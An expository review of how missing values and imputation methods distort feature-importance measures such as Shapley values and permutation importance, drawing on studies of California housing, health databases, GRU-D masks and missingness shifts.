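| Method | Prediction error, 20% missing | Shapley error, 20% missing | Prediction error, 80% missing | Shapley error, 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
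| XGBoost, no imputation | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.231 | 0.346 |
| Column average | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.243 | 0.136 |
| MICE | 0.239 | 0.077 | 0.263 | 0.090 |
| DIMV | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.260 | 0.073 |
| missForest | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.233 | 0.098 |
| SOFT-IMPUTE | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.254 | 0.106 |
| GAIN | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.293 | 0.151 |

In the runs labelled 80%, XGBoost predicted prices best and had by far the largest Shapley error. DIMV had the smallest Shapley error in both columns but did not predict best in either. Vo and colleagues conclude that a lower prediction error need not mean more accurate Shapley values. How closely the two errors agree depends on the rows compared. Among the six imputation methods, the rankings by prediction error and by Shapley error have a correlation of 0.84 at 20% missing and 0.09 at 80%. The two-variable example shows how importance can change when predictions do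 not, since filling the gaps in x₂ with 0.8x₁ left every prediction unchanged and moved all of x₁'s importance to x₂.

For the digits and glass datasets, the team instead compared Shapley error with imputation accuracy. On the digits, missForest was best on both measures at every missing rate. On the glass data with 40% missing, SOFT-IMPUTE's imputed values were closest to the deleted ones, but DIMV had the smaller Shapley error, 0.057 against 0.062.

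The Shapley error is measured against the scores from complete data, so it shows how well a method recovers full-data importance. When a district's income is missing and the average is used instead, a contribution of zero is correct, but it still counts as an error. For one standardised variable with the right slope, the error from this source alone is β²m, which quadruples as the missing rate m rises from 20% to 80%. Under mean imputation, the Shapley error rose from 0.019 to 0.049 on the diabetes data but fell on the California data, which is another reason to doubt the California results at higher missing rates.

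Vo and colleagues suggest that future explanation methods should account for how often the analyst imputed each variable. They expect often-imputed variables to be less reliable and therefore relatively low in importance. Lowering these variables' scores for this reason would make it impossible to tell a useless variable from a useful one with many missing values. Reporting each variable's completeness next to its score would warn readers about imputation while still letting them tell the two apart.

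*Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) confirms the imputation bias when sites such as hospitals pool their records but some never collected certain variables. Imputing those variables first gave Shapley values with a mean squared error up to 3.1 times that of methods without imputation. The size of the bias depended on which other variables the calculation treated as known. The paper proposes leaving the missing variables unfilled and using the incomplete sites only to reduce noise in the estimate from a single site. In simulations, this cut the error to between an eighth and a third of the single-site error.

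Vo and colleagues averaged ten runs, which also hides how uncertain any one imputed table is. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) notes that neither their study nor two similar ones measured how much this uncertainty adds to the variance of the scores. The usual way to measure it is multiple imputation, which fills the table several times and compares the results.

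### How XGBoost handles a gap

XGBoost's rise from 0.33 to 0.69 is harder to interpret because it isn't clear what kind of model produced the other scores. Vo and colleagues describe both the reference, fitted to the original data, and the imputed workflows as linear regression. If so, part of the difference between 0.15 and 0.33 comes from the type of model. A tree can combine latitude and longitude to pick out an expensive stretch of coast, while a linear model can only make prices change at a constant rate from north to south and from east to west. But in the same passage they name XGBoost as the prediction model for regression, and SimulaMet describes training XGBoost on the complete data and on every imputed table.

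The results don't settle whether all the California models were trees. Linear regression explains only about 60% of the variance in these prices even with complete data, which would leave a prediction error of about 0.4 on standardised prices. Every prediction error in the table is below 0.32, which suggests trees throughout. But XGBoost's Shapley error in California stayed near 0.35 at every missing rate, while on the diabetes data it grew from 0.063 to 0.224. The California error might stay flat like this if most of it came from a fixed difference such as the model type. Comparing the Shapley values of XGBoost and a linear model, both on complete data, would show how much the model type contributes.

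XGBoost builds its prediction from many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree splits the records at a threshold, such as an income level, but records with no income must also go one way or the other. In *XGBoost*, Chen and Guestrin (2016) give each split a default direction for these records. For each possible threshold, the program tries sending all the records with missing values to the left and then to the right, and it keeps the threshold and direction that reduce the training loss most.

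A missing value can then get a contribution of its own. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, y equals x, and half the values of x are missing completely at random. The tree separates 1 from −1 and must send the missing values down one of the two branches, say the one for 1. That branch then holds the observed 1s, which are a quarter of all records and have an outcome of 1, and the missing values, which are half of all records and have an average outcome of 0. It therefore predicts 0.33, and every missing value contributes +0.33 although it gives no information about y. The next tree can reduce this to 0.11, and later trees bring it closer to zero. After the first tree, the mean absolute contribution of x over all records is 0.5, which is its complete-data score times its completeness. The default direction assigns some of that score to missing values without increasing the total.

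This fits the plots by Vo and colleagues, but it can't explain the size of the effect. With 40% of the California data missing, missing values for median income raised some predictions by as much as 1.6, while missing values for latitude and longitude lowered some by about 1.2. With 80% of the diabetes data missing, missing values for body mass index and blood pressure always raised the prediction, and missing values for two of the blood measurements mostly lowered it. Contributions of opposite sign can cancel, so the scores could grow while the predictions stayed accurate.

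If 80% of the incomes really were missing from the test records, most of the 0.69 must have come from the gaps. For the known incomes to produce it alone, their contributions would have to average about 3.5, several times the standard deviation of prices. Since the incomes were deleted at random, such a large contribution from the gaps suggests overfitting, or explanation software that sends missing values down a different branch than XGBoost does. The second possibility is easy to check, because a record's Shapley values must add up to its prediction minus the average prediction.

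Missing values don't always produce such a shift in boosted trees. In the dementia score *ITU-DESC*, the top six variables stayed the same when CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, handled the missing values itself. The variable that moved most, how long participants had used a mobile phone, fell from 25th to 34th of 38. But rankings can hide changes in the size of the scores. The top three variables in California could stay in the same order even if all their scores doubled.

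### Trees that prefer incomplete variables

Some older tree programs favour variables with gaps for a purely statistical reason. They choose splits using the Gini index, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of records in one of two classes. The index is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a pure group. The Gini gain of a split is the original group's index minus the average index of the two new groups. The programs compute each variable's gain using only the records that have a value for that variable.

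Strobl (2005), in *Statistical Sources of Variable Selection Bias in Classification Tree Algorithms*, worked out what this does to a useless variable, whose true gain is zero. In a sample of n records, the estimated index is too low by G/n on average, where G is the true index. After a split, each of the two smaller groups is too low by G divided by its own size. Weighted by size, these two errors add up to 2G/n. The estimated gain is therefore too high:

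$$E[\text{estimated gain}] = \left(G - \frac{G}{n}\right) - \left(G - \frac{2G}{n}\right) = \frac{G}{n}$$

With evenly mixed classes, a useless variable recorded for 1,000 patients has an expected gain of 0.0005 at any fixed threshold, while one recorded for 50 patients has an expected gain of 0.01. The gain also varies more between samples when fewer patients have a recorded value, so a sparse variable is more likely to have a high gain by chance.

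A second effect works in the opposite direction, because the program keeps the best threshold it finds and a variable with fewer values gives it fewer to try. Strobl tested which effect is stronger with ten useless variables, nine of them complete. An unbiased program would choose each one 10% of the time, but the actual program chose the tenth variable more often as more of its values went missing. Importance scores that add up the gains from such splits have the same bias, and random forests built from these trees can have it too. Here missing data raises a variable's score even though neither its values nor their absence predicts anything.

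XGBoost largely avoids this bias because it evaluates every variable on the same records. With squared error, the gain of a split is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(\sum_{L} g)^2}{n_L + \lambda} + \frac{(\sum_{R} g)^2}{n_R + \lambda} - \frac{(\sum g)^2}{n + \lambda}\right] - \gamma$$

where g is a record's current error, L and R are the two branches, and λ and γ are penalties that discourage complicated trees. The sums include the records with gaps. Without the penalties, a useless variable's expected gain at a fixed threshold is half the noise variance, however many of its values are missing. A slight bias may remain because the program tries each threshold on an incomplete variable in two directions. With 20% of its values missing, a variable offers about 1.6 times as many splits as a complete one.

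For a useful variable, the XGBoost formula can penalise missing values more heavily than the completeness rule does. In the example where y equals x, the first split removes all the variance of y when x is complete, a third of it when half the values are missing, and 5% when only a tenth are recorded. The Gini gain on observed records would be the same in all three cases. Selection bias of the kind Strobl describes is therefore unlikely to explain why median income rises in importance in XGBoost.

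Few importance scores avoid this problem. Loh and Zhou, in *Variable Importance Scores*, compared twelve methods on variables that had no relation to the outcome. Eight gave scores that were too high or too low even without missing values. Of the other four, only GUIDE, their own method, stayed unbiased when values were missing. GUIDE includes a step that estimates and corrects the bias.

### Twenty-five equally important variables

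Real datasets such as California's have no known correct importance scores. In *The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers*, Shadbahr, Roberts and colleagues (2023) therefore generated 1,000 records in which 25 variables were equally important by design. They deleted 25% or 50% of the entries completely at random, imputed them with five methods and trained five kinds of classifier.

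They measured the usual distance between each imputed value and the deleted one, compared the distribution of each variable with the original, and compared the overall shape of the imputed dataset with the original by projecting both onto many random directions. The rankings by distance often differed from those by the other two measures. Mean imputation tended to have the smallest distance on these data and MICE the largest, but MICE reproduced the overall shape best. Filling gaps with the average tends to keep individual errors small, but it creates a spike in the middle of the variable's distribution that the real data lack.

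The imputation method made little difference to how well the classifiers performed. For three of them, the team compared two models that both classified well, one trained on data imputed with MICE and the other on the worst imputation among the high-performing models. Because of how they generated the data, each variable's Shapley values should have been symmetric around the centre. The skew was smaller with MICE for 21 of the 25 variables in a random forest, 19 in NGBoost and 15 in XGBoost.

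Shadbahr and colleagues take this as evidence that models trained on poorly imputed data give spurious importance to some variables. The random forest result is strong, but the XGBoost result isn't, because a fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 25 throws about one time in five. Skew is also an indirect measure of importance. It shows that high and low values of a variable no longer affect predictions symmetrically, but a variable can have skewed Shapley values and still have the same average absolute score as the other 24. A direct test would compare those 25 averages. Deleting half the values of only five variables would then show whether those five score lower than the other 20, as the theorem for mean imputation predicts.

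## Health databases: do often-missing variables score lower?

Under the completeness rule, a variable that loses half its values at random also loses half its leave-out importance. If gaps were the main influence on scores, the variables with the most gaps in a hospital database would tend to rank near the bottom. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* and didn't find it. But Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) reported in *Imputation for prediction* that a variable is on average half as important in records where its value is imputed as in records where it is present. These results can both be right, because the first study compares different variables with each other, while the second compares the same variable across records where it is present or imputed.

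### Thirteen tasks from four databases

The benchmark used data from more than 20,000 trauma cases in French hospitals (Traumabase), about 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston (MIMIC-III), half a million British volunteers (UK Biobank) and a US household health survey. Perez-Lebel and colleagues defined 13 prediction tasks. Ten were classifications, such as whether a patient would go into septic shock, and three predicted a number, such as a person's income. All the missing values were already in the records, and within each task some variables had far more of them than others.

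The study used gradient-boosted decision trees, the family that includes XGBoost, with linear models for comparison, but no neural networks. The team calculated each variable's permutation importance, averaged over ten shuffles, and plotted it against the variable's missing rate, with a smoothed trend line for each task. They found no association. Variables with more than 80% of their values missing seemed as important as the others.

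This result is more surprising because the variables were only weakly correlated. On average, a variable had a correlation above 0.3 with only 12% of the others, and with only 2 or 3% in the intensive-care tasks, so the other variables could rarely make up for a missing value. In the two-variable example, the permutation importance of x₂ was 2q, and it stays 2q if the shuffle moves missing entries along with recorded values. So, other things being equal, a variable with 80% of its values missing should score about a fifth of what it would score if complete.

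Rarely ordered hospital tests may be more informative than routine ones, because doctors tend to order an expensive or unpleasant test when they expect the result to be useful. A test that is five times as informative as a routine measurement, but recorded a fifth as often, gets the same score. The fact that a value is missing can also help predict the outcome, which would raise the scores of variables with many gaps. Adding a mask to the imputed data improved predictions in the benchmark, so some of its gaps were probably informative.

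Doctors' choices can explain only part of the result, though, because only seven of the tasks use hospital records. The other six use UK Biobank and the household survey, where most participants went through a standard set of questions and measurements. Surveys can have a similar pattern, for instance if only people with jobs answer a question about working hours. But these six tasks also showed no association, which suggests that something else contributed.

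### Selection and statistical power

One possible explanation is how the team chose the variables. In 11 of the 13 tasks, they tested each variable separately against the outcome, using a third of the records, and kept up to 100 with the strongest link. The test statistic is roughly proportional to qr², where q is the share of records in which the variable is recorded and r is its correlation with the outcome. This holds whether the test skips missing values or fills them with the average, as long as they are missing completely at random. A variable recorded in one case out of ten therefore needs ten times the r² of a complete variable to be kept, so the sparse variables that are kept are unusually informative.

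Such a filter can hide the effect of gaps completely. Suppose each variable's score is its usefulness times its completeness, and half as many variables reach any given level of usefulness as reach half that level. Take two equally large groups of variables, one complete and one half missing:

| Score | Complete variables | Half-missing variables |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 80 | 40 |
| Above 2 | 40 | 20 |
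| Above 4 | 20 | 10 |

If the analyst keeps only variables that score above 1, half of these score above 2 in both groups, and a quarter score above 4. Missing values have halved the score of every incomplete variable, but a plot of the remaining variables shows no trend. The effect appears only in how many variables pass the filter. With other distributions of usefulness, the filter may weaken the association without removing it. Comparing the missing rates of the variables the team kept and rejected would show how much the filter matters.

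The benchmark may also have lacked the statistical power to detect an association. Suppose the completeness rule holds exactly, missing rates are spread evenly from 0 to 90%, and usefulness varies so much that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. The correlation between the logarithms of completeness and importance is then about 0.25. A test at the usual 5% significance level would detect it about 70% of the time in a task with 100 variables, but only 12% of the time in a task with a dozen. Without the logarithms, a few very high scores dominate the comparison, so the correlation drops to about 0.03 and detecting it reliably would take thousands of variables.

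Real importance scores also contain noise, which matters most when the model predicts badly. For breast cancer in UK Biobank, the area under the curve was about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If 100 variables shared that 0.09 difference equally, each would account for less than 0.001. Pooling all 13 tasks would give around 1,000 variables and a much more powerful test, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues based their conclusion on the separate trend lines.

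The benchmark is good evidence that a variable with many gaps can still matter to a model, which supports the team's advice to keep such variables. It is much weaker evidence that gaps don't affect a variable's score, because it doesn't show what any of these variables would have scored with complete data.

### The same variable, recorded and imputed

Le Morvan and Varoquaux compared each variable with itself to avoid differences between variables. They used 19 general-purpose datasets, on subjects such as house prices, taxi trips and wine quality, and deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random. They filled the gaps either with missForest or, as DIMV does, with a formula for normally distributed variables. Their wider study trained XGBoost and two neural networks (a plain one and SAINT, a transformer designed for tables), but they tested importance only on XGBoost.

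For the two most important variables in each dataset, permutation importance was calculated separately among test records where the variable's value was imputed and among those where it was present. On average, variables were half as important when imputed, but many were only a tenth as important and some were just as important.

An imputed value contains only the information that the other variables carry about the missing one. In the two-variable example, suppose the analyst fills the gaps in x₂ with 0.8x₁ and the model has no mask. Shuffling real values of x₂ raises the loss by 2. Shuffling imputed values raises it by 1.28, because they vary less. The ratio, 0.64, is the share of x₂'s variance that x₁ explains.

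Imputation accuracy in the 19 datasets roughly fits this explanation. With 20% of the values missing, the best method explained about 50 percentage points more of the variance in the missing values than column averages, which explain almost none. With 50% missing, the advantage was about 30 points. However, these figures cover all variables, while the importance test covered only the top two in each dataset.

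The example also suggests why the ratio varied so much. A model with a mask can use x₁ instead of the imputed x₂, which gives x₂ an importance of zero in those records, or it can use a mixture of the two. The ratio can therefore be anywhere between 0 and 0.64 while the predictions stay the same. In the experiment, importance fell significantly more with a mask when variables were imputed with missForest, but the mask made no significant difference with the normal-distribution formula.

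A ratio of one half therefore doesn't mean that a missing variable still supplies half its information. If a variable is half missing and its imputed values are half as important as real ones, it keeps 75% of its complete-data score, compared with 50% under the completeness rule. But imputation is unlikely to explain the lack of association in the health databases, because their variables were too weakly correlated to predict each other well. Elaborate imputation didn't consistently beat filling in averages there.

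The average ratio may be too high to apply to all variables, because Le Morvan and Varoquaux chose the top two variables using all the test records, including those with imputed values. This favours variables that stay important when imputed. Deleting values at random is a strength because it makes the records with and without a value comparable. In hospital data, patients who had a test may be much sicker than those who didn't, so the same ratio would mix the effect of imputation with differences between patients.

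The ratio could also differ for neural networks. Better imputation improved the plain network's predictions more than XGBoost's, so the network may rely more on imputed values. Adding a mask that showed which values were missing generally improved predictions, while adding a scrambled mask made both networks predict worse. The networks therefore seem to treat real and imputed values differently when they can tell them apart.

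### How both results can hold

Suppose a model uses three independent variables and leaves their gaps unfilled:

| Share of records with a value | Importance where present | Importance where missing | Overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | – | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 | 0 | 1 |

In the health databases, plotting variables' overall importance against their missing rates shows no trend. But when each incomplete variable is compared between the records that include it and those that don't, it contributes nothing where it is missing. Imputation would make this difference smaller, as in the 19 datasets. The lack of an overall trend depends on the less often recorded variables being more informative, whether because of doctors' choices or because of how the analyst selected the variables.

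Researchers could measure both effects in the same data by deleting values at random from the best-recorded variables in the hospital tasks and retraining the models. If those variables lost importance in proportion to the deletions, the original lack of association between missingness and importance would have to come from differences between variables.

### Coma scores, temperature and pH

*Learning Representations of Missing Data for Predicting Patient Outcomes* (Malone, García-Durán and Niepert, 2019) compared recorded and missing values in a clinical model that was partly a neural network. Single-layer neural encoders turned each kind of data into a vector. When data were missing, the method learned an additional vector for the patient, influenced by patients with similar admission details and initial diagnoses. A linear model then used the vectors to predict how long the patient would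 stay in hospital. The importance analysis used a model trained on 100 labelled cases from MIMIC-III.

Temperature and blood pH influenced the predictions most, and they contributed about as much when missing as when recorded. But the motor-response score from the Glasgow coma scale, which rates a patient's level of consciousness, contributed about six times as much when recorded as when missing. Malone and colleagues take the temperature and pH results as a sign that their method fills in useful information from similar patients.

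That is possible, but a variable can make a large contribution without being very informative. The team measured the absolute size of each variable's contribution, without subtracting the average contribution as a Shapley value does. If a missing temperature added half a day to the predicted stay of every patient without a reading, it would count as a half-day contribution, even though it didn't help distinguish those patients from each other.

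On the team's normalised scale, the average prediction error was 0.30 lower for patients with a recorded motor-response score than for patients without one. The difference was 0.10 for temperature and only 0.001 for pH. The small difference for pH may mean that the method replaced missing values well, or that pH mattered little for accuracy. These comparisons also involve different patients, and some patients' stays may have been easier to predict.

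### Albumin and HbA1c before joint replacement

In *Evaluating the methodological suitability of partial dependence plots and Shapley additive explanations*, Joachim, Sparks and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest to predict complications within 30 days of a hip or knee replacement. Their data covered 517,826 operations and 20 variables. They filled gaps in the laboratory results with the median. For elective surgery and recent weight loss, they treated missing values as a separate category. The table shows the four variables with the most gaps. Its first ranking comes from their analysis of missing data and its second from average absolute Shapley values.

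| Variable | Missing | Rank out of 20 | Shapley rank out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin (a blood protein) | 44.9% | 5 | 6 |
| Elective surgery | 60.7% | 14 | 11 |
| Weight loss over 10% | 60.7% | 20 | 10 |
| HbA1c (average blood sugar over recent months) | 90.2% | 13 | 20 |

Albumin ranked high in both lists although nearly half its values were missing. Its Shapley score was 0.012. If the result for mean imputation roughly holds for this model, dividing that score by the fraction of albumin values recorded estimates its score with complete data, about 0.022. That is still below the top four variables, which scored between 0.028 and 0.050, so the missing values probably had little effect on albumin's rank.

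HbA1c's rank is much less certain. It came 13th in one list and last in the other. About 10% of patients had a recorded value, which could have reduced its Shapley score tenfold. The model still had about 40,000 training patients with a value, so it had enough examples to learn from. HbA1c may also have added little because diabetes was already among the variables.

Weight loss ranked tenth by Shapley value, which is odd because only 314 patients had lost enough weight to qualify, too few to add much to an average over half a million operations. Its score probably came largely from whether the hospital had filled in the field.

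Joachim and colleagues argue that the four variables improved the model, because the area under the curve was 0.678 with them and 0.648 without them. However, they had tuned the settings of the model that scored 0.678. With default settings, the model with all 20 variables scored 0.649. If the reduced model also used default settings, the four variables together added less than 0.001. A high rank among the 20 variables would then be poor evidence of how much a variable improved the predictions.

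### A stable dementia ranking with few gaps

In the dementia score *ITU-DESC*, the top six variables were the same however the researchers handled gaps, but the 38 variables had few gaps. The highest missing rate was 17.8%, for a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, and only one other variable was missing in more than 10% of participants. Under the completeness rule, gaps would reduce the importance of any of these variables by at most 18%. The top variable, age, had no gaps and alone gave an area under the curve of 0.80, compared with 0.85 for all 38 variables.

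Gaps may have had a larger effect earlier, when the researchers chose those 38 variables from 7,977 candidates. They ran the selection ten times, filling the gaps with new random draws each time, and kept the variables that passed in at least eight rounds. To pass, a variable had to be more important than shuffled copies of the variables, which contain no information about the participant. Random draws don't either, so a variable with many gaps was harder to distinguish from the shuffled copies. Some informative but rarely recorded variables may therefore have been dropped before the final ranking, and changing how the model handled gaps after that could not bring them back.

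## Laboratory tests whose absence predicts the outcome

In the cases so far, missing values have mostly lowered a variable's importance score. But they can raise it when the gaps themselves predict the outcome. A test can then score high because of when doctors order it, regardless of the results.

### When doctors order a test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this effect at two large Boston hospitals. They predicted whether each of the 669,452 patients seen in one year would be alive three years later, using data on 272 kinds of laboratory test and about 8.9 million test results. Every model also included age, sex and race.

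The first analysis used only whether a patient's file contained each test, not its result. Having the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of them, patients who had the test were less likely to survive. For the other 22, which include cholesterol and prostate tests, patients who had the test were more likely to survive, probably because doctors order these tests at routine check-ups.

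The team then compared a test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind). At least one of the two improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them. For example, few people have blood drawn at 4 am unless a doctor is worried about them. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a lower three-year survival rate (85.4%) than those whose count at 4 pm was abnormally high (91.4%) or abnormally low (93.0%).

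Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time. A patient who has one blood test often has several, so the 233 associations overlap heavily. The timing of a test may also reflect some biology, since certain blood levels vary over the day. But researchers can also mistake a sampling pattern for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a 24-hour glucose pattern in critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more intensive sampling of sicker patients.

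### Masks and clocks in recurrent networks

Two years before the Boston study, Che, Purushotham and colleagues built a network to use this signal (*Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, 2016). In intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, they calculated how often each variable was missing for each patient and correlated that rate with death and with 20 categories of diagnosis. Many of the correlations, both positive and negative, were strong, especially for variables that were rarely missing.

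Their network, GRU-D, receives three things for each variable at each time step: the value, a mask, and the time since the last measurement, δ. If the value is missing, the network fills the gap with a mixture of the last measurement and the variable's average:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\, x_{\text{last}} + (1-\gamma)\,\bar{x}, \qquad \gamma = e^{-\max(0,\; w\delta + b)}$$

Training fits a separate w and b for each variable. Suppose a patient's last lactate reading was 6, the average is 2, w is 0.1 per hour and b is 0. After five hours, γ is 0.61 and the network uses 4.4. After twenty hours, γ is 0.14 and it uses 2.5. A similar decay weakens the network's memory of earlier measurements.

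For predicting death in MIMIC-III, a standard recurrent network that filled gaps with averages had an area under the curve of 0.819. Adding the masks and times as extra inputs raised this to 0.838, and GRU-D reached 0.853. On the smaller PhysioNet dataset, the extra inputs alone didn't help (0.816 with them, 0.820 without), but GRU-D still reached 0.842. GRU-D has the same information about gaps as the network with extra inputs, so its advantage over that network comes from its design.

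In a more controlled test, Che and colleagues started with complete recordings of hand gestures. They made four versions of the data, deleting the same share of values from each but varying how strongly the missing rates correlated with the type of gesture. Networks without masks performed about equally well on all four, while networks with masks improved as the correlation rose. The networks with masks must therefore have been using information about which values were missing.

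GRU-D also makes importance harder to interpret. The filled-in lactate of 4.4 depends on the last result and how long ago it was measured, so the lactate column's score partly reflects timing even when the mask has its own score.

### A test with meaningless results

The extreme case is a test whose results are random numbers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients die. Doctors can see who looks ill, so they test 80% of the patients who will die and 20% of the others. That makes 160 tested patients in each group, so half of all tested patients die. Of the 680 untested patients, 40 die, or 5.9%.

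Sicker patients have more data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those in the fourth class of a standard health rating had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the first, healthiest class.

The table gives the expected squared error of the best model for each set of inputs, where the outcome is 1 for death and 0 for survival.

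| Inputs | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Neither value nor mask | 0.160 |
| Value, with gaps filled by random draws from real results | 0.160 |
| Mask | 0.118 |
| Value (filled by random draws) and mask | 0.118 |
| Value, with gaps filled by the exact average | 0.118 |

When random draws fill the gaps, the value has a leave-out importance of 0 and the mask has 0.042. A tool that treats the two as a single variable, "blood test", reports 0.042 for the test. A fully recorded variable whose values lower the loss by 0.03 would rank below it.

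Shapley values for single patients can be even more confusing. The average prediction is 20%, and the model predicts 50% for anyone tested, so the test contributes +30 percentage points for every tested patient. If the explanation shows this as one bar labelled with the test's name and result, a doctor could see a normal result appear to raise the risk of death by 30 points. The contribution correctly describes the model, but the label attributes it to the result instead of to the patient having been tested.

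Several common tools merge value and mask in this way. Boosted trees such as XGBoost handle missing values within the variable's own splits, so there is no separate mask to score. Permutation importance also merges them if the analyst shuffles the original column with its missing values included. That would give this test a score of 0.085, twice its leave-out importance, because the model would then treat many untested patients as tested and many tested patients as untested.

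The last row of the table shows the problem with scoring the mask and the value column separately. If the gaps are filled with the exact average and real results almost never equal it, a flexible model can recognise the gaps from the value column. Removing only the mask or only the value column then does not raise the loss, because the other still shows which results are missing. Each therefore scores zero, yet removing both raises the loss by 0.042.

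Under squared error, the importance of a mask by itself is

$$I_{\text{mask}} = q\,m\,(p_{\text{tested}} - p_{\text{untested}})^2$$

where p is the death rate in each group. The score is zero when doctors test everyone and rises to 0.042 when they test 32% of patients in the way described, so it moves in the opposite direction to the completeness rule. If they tested 32% at random, it would be zero again.

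A third of the Boston patients had a white blood cell count, and 7.1% of those tested had died by the end of follow-up. The overall survival rate of 95.0% implies that about 3.9% of the rest had died. By the formula, the mask for this test therefore explains only about 0.5% of the variance in survival. With 669,452 patients, even a weak association is highly significant, so the figure of 233 tests shows how widespread the signal is, not how strong.

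A merged score can also hide a useful value. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) describes emergency patients whom doctors ask about blood-thinning drugs. A patient with a severe brain injury may be unable to answer, so any answer makes a brain injury less likely. If taking the drug makes a brain injury more likely, then for a patient who reports taking it, the value might add 10 percentage points to the predicted risk while the presence of an answer subtracts 10. A tool that added the two together would give the drug history a score of zero.

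Catoire and colleagues distinguish the probability of the outcome given the known values from its probability given both those values and the pattern of gaps. With enough data, a model can learn the second probability whatever causes the gaps, but the first may be impossible to learn when values are missing not at random. This matters for feature importance because people who ask how informative a drug history is are usually asking about the first probability, while a network with a mask learns the second.

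### When a gap identifies the source

Merging two datasets can also create gaps that predict an outcome, without any doctor's decision. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, combined about 100,000 clinical records with 253,680 records from a telephone survey. The clinical records contained HbA1c and blood glucose, the two measurements that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, but the survey collected neither. Kishore and Navaneethan filled in the missing values with the median in 71.7% of the training records.

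Their combined model had an area under the curve of 0.848, while a model trained only on the clinical records had 0.978. They call the difference of 0.130 the "cost of imputation" and argue that imputation also suppresses the Shapley scores of HbA1c and glucose. But the clinical model was tested only on people with known values for both, while most people in the combined test had neither. When the team used the clinical model for the clinical patients and the combined model for everyone else, the overall area under the curve rose by only 0.0015. So the combined model was probably already using the two measurements fairly well where they existed, and most of the 0.130 reflects measurements that nobody took.

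The importance of HbA1c in the merged table has two parts. The first is how well its values separate diabetics from non-diabetics among the clinical patients, diluted because only 28% of records have a value. The second is how well a record's source predicts diabetes. A record with exactly the median HbA1c and median glucose almost certainly comes from the survey, so if diabetes is more common in one source, a model can use these values to recognise the source and improve its predictions. This second part depends on how the two organisations recruited people and how many records the researchers took from each, not on blood sugar. Adding another 100,000 survey records would therefore change the score of HbA1c even if its relation to diabetes stayed the same.

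The same problem may affect variables that only the survey collected. High blood pressure ranked first of 12 variables by Shapley value and last by permutation importance. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the difference to its interaction with high cholesterol and with a separate variable for hypertension. But the table has two columns for nearly the same condition, which suggests that each source supplied one. If so, no patient had real values for both, and part of the apparent interaction between medical conditions could come from the model identifying each record's source. Calculating the scores separately for each source would settle this, because all the records in each calculation would then share a source.

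### When testing habits change

A score that depends on testing habits may become wrong when the habits change. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) calls this a missingness shift, meaning that the reasons for the gaps change while the patients stay the same. In its example, a regional healthcare provider had a COVID-19 vaccination on record for 40.5% of 121,329 adults. Public health data put the region's true share between 75.7% and 90.3%. The provider's figure was lower because many people got their vaccine elsewhere. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded share would jump without any change in the patients.

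Such a shift can reverse an importance ranking. In one of their simulations, two variables were identical copies of whatever determined the outcome. In the training data, the first copy was missing 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The rates then swapped. Missing values appeared as zeros, with no mask to mark them. A linear model trained on the original data relied mainly on the second copy. After the swap, its squared error was 1.26 times the variance of the outcome, which is worse than always predicting the average. A linear model trained on the new data relied on the first copy and had an error of 0.18. XGBoost had an error of 0.17 with or without retraining, because it could learn to use whichever copy had a value.

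Zhou and colleagues prove that a mask solves this problem if the gaps are random or depend only on variables that are always recorded. The best prediction for each pattern of gaps then stays the same, and only the frequency of the patterns changes. The proof doesn't cover gaps that depend on how ill the patient is, the kind that make a mask predictive.

In the meaningless test example, the model learned to predict a 50% risk of death for tested patients and 5.9% for the rest. The table shows the results of applying that model under four testing policies, each with a death rate of 20%.

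| Who gets the test after deployment | Loss of the old model | Loss of predicting 20% for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of those who die, 20% of others (unchanged) | 0.118 | 0.160 |
| 60% of those who die, 10% of others | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| 30% of all patients, at random | 0.201 | 0.160 |
| Everyone | 0.250 | 0.160 |

If doctors test fewer people but still choose the sickest, the model predicts almost as well as before. If the hospital starts testing every patient on admission, the model predicts a 50% risk of death for all of them and does much worse than a constant guess, even though more complete data normally improves predictions.

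Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, found the same pattern in trained networks. They simulated 100,000 records with 50 variables, trained models with half the values missing, and tested them with 25% or none missing. When missingness depended on the outcome, two models that could use the pattern of missing values predicted better than the true formula applied to complete data. After the shift to fewer missing values, these models often did worse than always predicting the average. Two imputation methods that made little use of the pattern were the least accurate before the shift, but they kept their accuracy afterwards. An analyst who chose a model by its accuracy on the original data would therefore have rejected these two methods.

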